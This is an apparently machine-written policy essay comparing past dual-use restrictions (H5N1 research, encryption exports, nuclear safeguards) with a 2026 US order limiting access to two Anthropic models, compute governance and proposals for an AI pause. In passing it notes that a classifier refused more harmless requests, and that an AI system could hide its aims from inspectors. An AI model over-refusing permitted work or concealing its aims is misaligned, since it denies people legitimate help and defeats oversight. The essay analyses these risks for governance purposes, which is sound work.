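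Open-weight models are closer to PGP. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A hosted model could end up in the same position if someone stole its weights, or partly so if someone distilled it.

The argument from foreign availability also depends on which ability is at issue. Michael Aaron Cody argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the order while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could do the minor tasks in the Amazon report, but Anthropic itself said none could match Mythos 5's best work. Encryption exporters never had such a lead, because foreign companies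 sold equally strong products.

### The five questions applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Officials said little in public about whom they feared. Their legal grounds concerned foreign military intelligence services, but criminals might also have exploited any bypass in a public product. Deterrence is more likely to work on the intelligence services than on the criminals.

The order restricted foreigners' access to two models, but in practice it stopped access for everyone. It did not restrict training, most research, or the models of any other company.

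The restriction controlled access at the developer's servers and worked immediately. It will remain effective only while the most dangerous abilities exist solely in models that a few companies host themselves. If open-weight models reach the level of Mythos 5, an order to one company will no longer prevent anyone from getting those abilities.

Almost everyone involved wanted the models back, including the customers who had built products on them, the foreign agencies that used them for defence, and Anthropic itself, which private investors valued at roughly $1 trillion. The government also had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model might have reduced confidence in the American AI industry. It never proposed stopping Anthropic from developing new models.

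Nobody has publicly shown that the restriction prevented an attack, and eighteen days is too short to measure any change in misuse. It did lead to a better classifier and earlier government access to future models, but users went nearly three weeks without the models and had more harmless requests refused afterwards. Foreign governments learned that Washington could suddenly cut off a tool they depended on, and Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged".

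## What the cases suggest for AI, and where readers of them disagree

In six cases, governments or scientists restricted part of a dual-use technology while most of the work on it continued. The table compares the cases on the same five questions.

| Case | What people feared | What the restriction covered | Chokepoint, and whether it lasted | Who wanted the work to continue | Effect on misuse, and the price |
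|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 experiments, 2011–13 | Terrorists and hostile states, then careless laboratories | Two papers, briefly; one family of experiments | Information failed; grants worked for laboratories that needed them | Virologists, the NIH, the WHO | No known misuse; experiments delayed by a year or more |
| US gain-of-function rules, 2014–26 | Laboratory accidents, lax funders | Federal money for risky experiments | Grants still work for universities but miss private laboratories | Microbiologists, patients' advocates | No known misuse to reduce; many low-risk studies suspended |
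| Encryption exports, 1990s | Foreign governments, terrorists, criminals | Sales of strong products abroad | Large software companies; weakened within a decade | Software companies, banks, privacy campaigners | Some intelligence kept, amount secret; weaker security for the public |
| Nuclear power, since 1957 | Governments that wanted bombs | Undeclared use of nuclear material | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium; still holds | Utilities, exporters, countries promised the technology | Few new nuclear states, partly thanks to inspection; about €160 million a year |
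| Nuclear fuel technology, since 1974 | Governments buying plants to make bombs | Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants | A handful of suppliers; weakened as designs leaked | France, Britain, Japan | Pakistan built a bomb anyway; India's power programme suffered |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 2026 | Foreign intelligence services, probably criminals | Foreigners' access to two models | Anthropic's servers; holds until other models catch up | Customers, allied governments, Anthropic | Unknown; 18 days without the models |

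### Why development continued

Nuclear power spread because governments could monitor the steps that lead from a civilian program to a weapon. A country can run reactors for decades without separating plutonium or enriching uranium to weapons grade, so inspectors know what to look for. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a control making officials willing to let a technology spread.

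Elsewhere the work continued mainly for other reasons. Encryption work went on because there were paying customers and foreign competitors and because, by the end, American judges treated source code as speech. France, Britain and Japan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel because the American decision did not bind them. The H5N1 pause and the later funding rules stopped only some experiments, so most virologists continued working. The order against Anthropic applied to access to two finished models, not to training.

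Nuclear power is therefore some evidence that a control can be adequate, while encryption mainly shows that officials could not stop a technology from spreading. People who accept these facts still draw at least four lessons for AI.

### The argument that targeted controls are enough

Officials feared that people would misuse published H5N1 experiments, strong encryption and civil reactors with disastrous results. No such disaster is known to have followed, and people got secure online banking from encryption and a good deal of their electricity from reactors.

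A further reason to prefer targeted controls for AI is that misusing a model requires access to it. A company can train a dangerous model and withhold it, or release it only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse particular requests and cut off a user immediately. So even someone who expects next year's models to be dangerous in the wrong hands can argue for restricting their release but not their training.

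Two of the reassuring outcomes this argument relies on came after the controls had ended, when the H5N1 papers were public and strong encryption was openly sold. These outcomes suggest that the technologies were less dangerous than feared, but they don't show that controls would work against a danger as serious as it looked. Nuclear inspection did face a proven danger for decades, but inspectors were monitoring a scarce material.

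Controls also need political support to last. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that American controls were steadier in the Cold War because companies did not want to anger their main backer, the federal government, and so accepted broad bans on sales to the Soviet Union and China. In 1960 the government paid for 65% of the country's research and development, and it had been the only buyer of semiconductors for the first four years of their production. By 2024 the federal share was 19% and businesses paid for 75%. Companies that depend on foreign sales now lobby against export controls, and the government alternates between strict and lax ones. Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing stricter controls with tax credits for the companies that lose sales. They admit that this looks like a handout to some of the richest companies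 in the world, but think it would give those companies less reason to oppose the controls.

### The argument that software controls leak

People who think that neither controls nor a pause will hold usually cite encryption. Vermeer, whose RAND study compares AI with four earlier technologies, calls the encryption export rules a cautionary tale. They probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who worried the agencies most could still get it. He advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

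On this view, knowledge would also spread despite a pause in AI development. Better training methods are ideas, which researchers publish and carry between companies. If some companies paused, others could use what those companies had learned.

Encryption is a poor guide to whether a pause on training could work, though, because one competent programmer could write a strong encryption program, while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The encryption case does show that finished software is easy to copy, so nobody can recall a published model. That is an argument for stricter checks before release, even though people cite the case against controlling released models.

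Vermeer thinks the failure was partly political. In 1979 the National Security Agency began talking openly with academics, and the two sides agreed that some research needed a limited security review. He attributes the policy's early success to that agreement and its later failure to the agreement's collapse. He probably gives consultation too much credit, since the voluntary review required little of researchers and few businesses yet wanted encryption. But that cooperation was plainly useful, and later officials lacked it when they tried to impose the Clipper chip on an industry that did not want it.

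### The argument that chips can serve as AI's uranium

Training an AI model takes compute, which is processing power measured in arithmetic operations. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) opposes treating chips like uranium, but it describes the concentrated supply chain that makes the idea attractive. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. One American company, Nvidia, dominates their design.

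*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using this concentration to make a pause enforceable. Engineers would build limits into the chips, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. A registry would track each chip from the factory to the data centre, and sellers would have to know who their customers were. Governments would license exports and set production quotas, and auditors would check the records. Some of this hardware is not ready, and the paper does not assume that governments have the will to build it.

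Any such agreement would need inspection. To learn how inspection works, Wasil and colleagues studied five earlier agreements and institutions: the IAEA, the START treaties that cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They described the purpose, powers and governance of each, along with a case in which a member broke or undermined it, and concluded that strong verification is essential. Under START I, each side kept inspectors around the clock at some of the other's sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to hold a restricted item. A member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand an inspection of another member at twelve hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse.

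The same study also shows the limits of inspection. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, while Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. Russia stopped American inspections of its own nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended the New START treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agreement between the United States and China could likewise break down over a dispute unrelated to AI. Because Wasil and colleagues looked for a violation in every case, their study cannot be used to estimate how often agreements fail.

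*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss chips. Baker (2023) argues that governments could make an AI treaty no harder to check than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling compute, point out two weaknesses in the comparison with uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. There is also no nuclear equivalent of publishing a trained model, which gives its abilities to people who never had the chips to train it.

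A deeper difficulty is that the compute needed for a given dangerous AI ability falls as engineers find better methods. The IAEA, by contrast, can keep using 8 kg as its measure for plutonium because the physics of a bomb stays the same. If, for illustration, the compute needed halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, and a limit that once covered only a few giant companies would have to cover many more organisations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges the problem and suggests that an expert panel regularly lower the limit.

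In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some regulatory proposals would give extra scrutiny to any cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second, which could do 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed. A cluster a tenth of that size, or roughly 10,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips released in 2022, would not trigger that scrutiny, but it could do 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed, and perhaps two or three times as long at the efficiency real clusters reach.

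*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the year's models, so Mythos and Fable may have used more compute. Kaplan himself still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chips look like a real chokepoint for the strongest models, but governments would have to keep tightening controls on them, which would increasingly burden ordinary computer users.

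### The argument that the analogies mislead

AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear comparison entirely, for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important geopolitical use of splitting atoms is the bomb. AI has no ingredient that governments can keep from others for long, because smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. And AI's strategic value rises gradually, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The commentary notes that training more physicists makes it easier for countries to build nuclear weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. It favors upgrading existing regulators and standards bodies instead, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization.

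Critics whom Hatz cites add that private companies lead AI development, that it moves quickly and unpredictably, and that governments have no shared fear of AI comparable to the fear that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts most of these differences and still defends the comparison. She found that scholars use nuclear history in three ways that do not depend on AI closely resembling uranium. They borrow its concepts, as in a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage the equipment needed to gain it. They take warnings from it, such as the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will refuse a scheme that locks in the leader's advantage. And they use it to show that serious people once considered very ambitious schemes, such as international ownership of all dangerous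 nuclear work. Her sample favors the comparison, because she left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations from it, but the warnings are useful even if AI does not resemble a bomb.

Rejecting the historical analogies weakens the case for targeted controls as well as the case for a pause. If nuclear inspection is no evidence that governments could enforce a limit on AI, then reactors, ciphers and bird flu are no evidence that targeted controls will be enough. The bodies that AI Frontiers prefers are analogies too. An aviation regulator certifies a machine that has one job and a long safety record, and a frontier model has neither. The point about gradual value is sound for economic and military competition but weaker for misuse, where there may be a threshold, such as when a model becomes able to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen.

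### RAND's conditional answer

Vermeer argues that the right precedent depends on what kind of technology AI proves to be. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four points: whether they carry serious safety or security risks, whether they are dual-use, whether they are hard to develop, and whether they depend on physical things that an authority can control. Nuclear technology meets all four. Encryption was risky and dual-use, but it was easy to develop and depended on nothing physical that an authority could control. He suggests borrowing from the nuclear model if dangerous AI is expensive to develop. If it is cheap, he suggests following genetic engineering, where researchers relied on shared norms instead of aggressive controls. If AI poses little risk, governments could fund it and leave most of the rules to the private sector, as they did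 with the internet.

Developments in the two years since the 2024 study suggest that a model can move from the expensive category to the cheap one. When a company first trains a frontier model, few others can match it, and the company can keep it on its own servers. But Bloomfield and Gordon estimate that recent Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones, and Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their models. An ability that a government could at first guard like uranium may be as hard to guard as a common laboratory technique a year or two later.

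This is a problem because Vermeer's remedy for cheap and dangerous AI, relying on norms, is the weakest of the three. He classes recombinant DNA as not dual-use, which fits what the scientists at Asilomar discussed but not the Soviet weapons programme's use of genetic engineering in the same years. Norms also depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, despite his government's rules and other biologists' warnings. Some researchers had known about it and did not stop him. He went to prison for three years, but the babies had already been born. Most scientists kept to the norm, which is a good result if a violation harms only a few people, but not if it could kill millions.

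Vermeer also expected a moratorium on AI to fail without broad agreement about the risks. A 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, but the industry, including many signatories, ignored it. He acknowledged that a serious incident might change this.

### How long controls take to build

The IAEA opened in July 1957, 43 months after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material came in 1971, more than seventeen years after the speech.

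AI is moving on a different timescale. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Most of its tasks involve software. Public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported a doubling time of roughly four months, down from about seven. It reported that Claude models went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to tasks of 12 hours two years later.

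A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would double twelve times in the 43 months it took to open the IAEA. If it started at 27 hours, it would reach about 110,000 hours, or 55 years of one person's full-time work. Over the seventeen years to the 1971 agreement, it would double more than 55 times, which mainly shows that no such trend could last that long.

So governments cannot expect an AI inspectorate built at the speed of the 1950s to be ready for the models that prompted it. Vermeer describes the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet see what harm it will do, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. Rapid progress shortens the time between these two stages.

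Some controls may still come in time. Much of the seventeen years went on diplomacy, and the inspection methods were fairly simple. Officials can act quickly when they already have the power. They restricted Anthropic's models three days after release, and Anthropic had a better classifier ready within three weeks. The length of task a model can complete is also a poor measure of danger. A model that can do a month of programming might greatly help a hacker, but it does not give a terrorist a laboratory, equipment to grow pathogens or practice in using them.

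AI can also speed up part of defence. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. After that, defence could move only as fast as people could repair the flaws. This delay helps attackers, who need to exploit only one. The nuclear safeguards also came late, and the world got through the gap, but at the time almost no one except governments could make bomb material, and software has no similar protection.

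### What Anthropic called for in June 2026

News reports in June 2026 said that Anthropic wanted a global pause on AI. Their source was *When AI builds itself*, an essay the company's research institute published on 4 June, five days before the company released Fable 5. The essay describes how much AI already contributes to building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. If the trend continues, a model might eventually design its successor without human help, which the company calls recursive self-improvement.

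Anthropic asked for less than the headlines implied. It thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up (Chan and O'Brien, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026). Its condition was that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The company compared the AI race to nuclear arms control (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

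The essay mentions misuse, including mass surveillance and automated manipulation, but focuses on the risk that people could lose control of AI systems. The precedents are therefore relevant to the proposal mainly for what the nuclear cases show about verification.

Reactions were mixed. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace. Fortune doubted that competitors would agree when three of the main laboratories were preparing to go public. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, pointed out that humanity had survived the three years since the last call for a pause. Three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a rare event, and Anthropic's warning was about systems that did not yet exist. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives,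 asked the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

By the end of the year the discussion had turned to what a limit would measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could in principle stay within the limit and still produce a far more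 capable model.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much AI research the AI does itself, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out principles for legislation, which include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A speed limit is closer to a targeted control than to a halt, since companies could still develop AI, but more slowly.

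### Whether temporary pauses become permanent

Some opponents of an AI pause would accept a short one but doubt that it would stay short. Past pauses give them some support.

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the risks | About two years | Work resumed under guidelines |
| American reprocessing of nuclear fuel, 1977 | Indefinite | About four years | Legal again, but no company has opened a plant |
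| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | Three months | Permanent | Parliament closed them for good |
| H5N1 transmission experiments, 2012 | 60 days | A year, or longer with US money | Work resumed under funding conditions |
| US funding for risky influenza, SARS and MERS work, 2014 | Until officials had new rules | Just over three years | Work resumed under review |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2025 | 120 days | Over 14 months, and some projects still wait | Federal funding bar on the most dangerous work |
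| Foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 2026 | No stated end | 18 days | Access restored |

None of the three fixed-term pauses ended on time, but work resumed in four of the seven cases, usually under new rules. The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often restricted work resumes, but they do suggest why some of it did and some didn't. Where it didn't, Germany already had a strong movement against nuclear power, American reprocessing was losing money, and the officials who ended the 2025 suspension did not trust the reviewers who might have approved the research. Where work resumed, people with influence wanted it back and had agreed on rules for it.

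AI companies have more money and customers than any of those researchers had, so a government might find it harder to maintain an AI pause than to end one. Rivalry can also end a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The pause still helped to produce a 1963 treaty in which the three governments permanently banned tests above ground.

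Opponents of a pause have a better argument about AI itself. A pause that lasts until someone proves AI is safe might never end, because a system could hide its aims even from people who examine it closely. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so a company that restarted could train a much larger model than the one it had put aside, and governments might extend the pause for fear of that jump. Enforcing the pause would get harder each year, because cheaper chips and better methods would let smaller groups reach the limit, and inspectors would have to watch more people.

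These problems are smaller for a pause that aims only at misuse. Officials could tie its end to a specific control, such as a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders, or safeguards that withstand a set number of hours of attack by testers. They could also raise a compute limit in steps to avoid a sudden jump, and write the pause so that it lapses unless a legislature votes to renew it. An expiry date would stop a pause from continuing merely because nobody had replaced it, though it would not have saved Germany's reactors, which parliament voted to close.

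### When fear of misuse alone would justify a pause

Fear of misuse alone supports a pause only when no targeted control would work in time and the expected harm from going ahead exceeds the harm from delay.

An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose the next generation of models would add a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, which is an expected 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a pause would remove this added risk but delay medicines and other benefits worth 50,000 lives a year. A targeted control that stopped nine attacks in ten would leave 10,000 expected deaths a year, so it would be much better than the pause. A control that stopped only four in ten would leave 60,000, so the pause would be better. With these numbers, a control has to stop more than half of the attacks to be better than the pause.

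The case for a pause also depends on how much risk it removes. If rivals carried on and the pause removed only half the risk, the remaining 50,000 expected deaths and the 50,000 lost to delay would equal the 100,000 expected without a pause. Nobody knows the real probability either. If it were 0.01% a year instead of 1%, the expected deaths without a pause would fall to 1,000, far fewer than the 50,000 lost to delay. The H5N1 board faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it had to judge a danger that nobody could measure.

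If a control is merely late, it calls for a short pause, from when the danger arrives until the control is ready. The pause need not stop training, since withholding the model's release would often be enough and researchers could keep working with it. Fear of misuse would justify stopping training if thieves could steal the model, if the developer's staff or government might misuse it, or if the developer intended to publish the weights.
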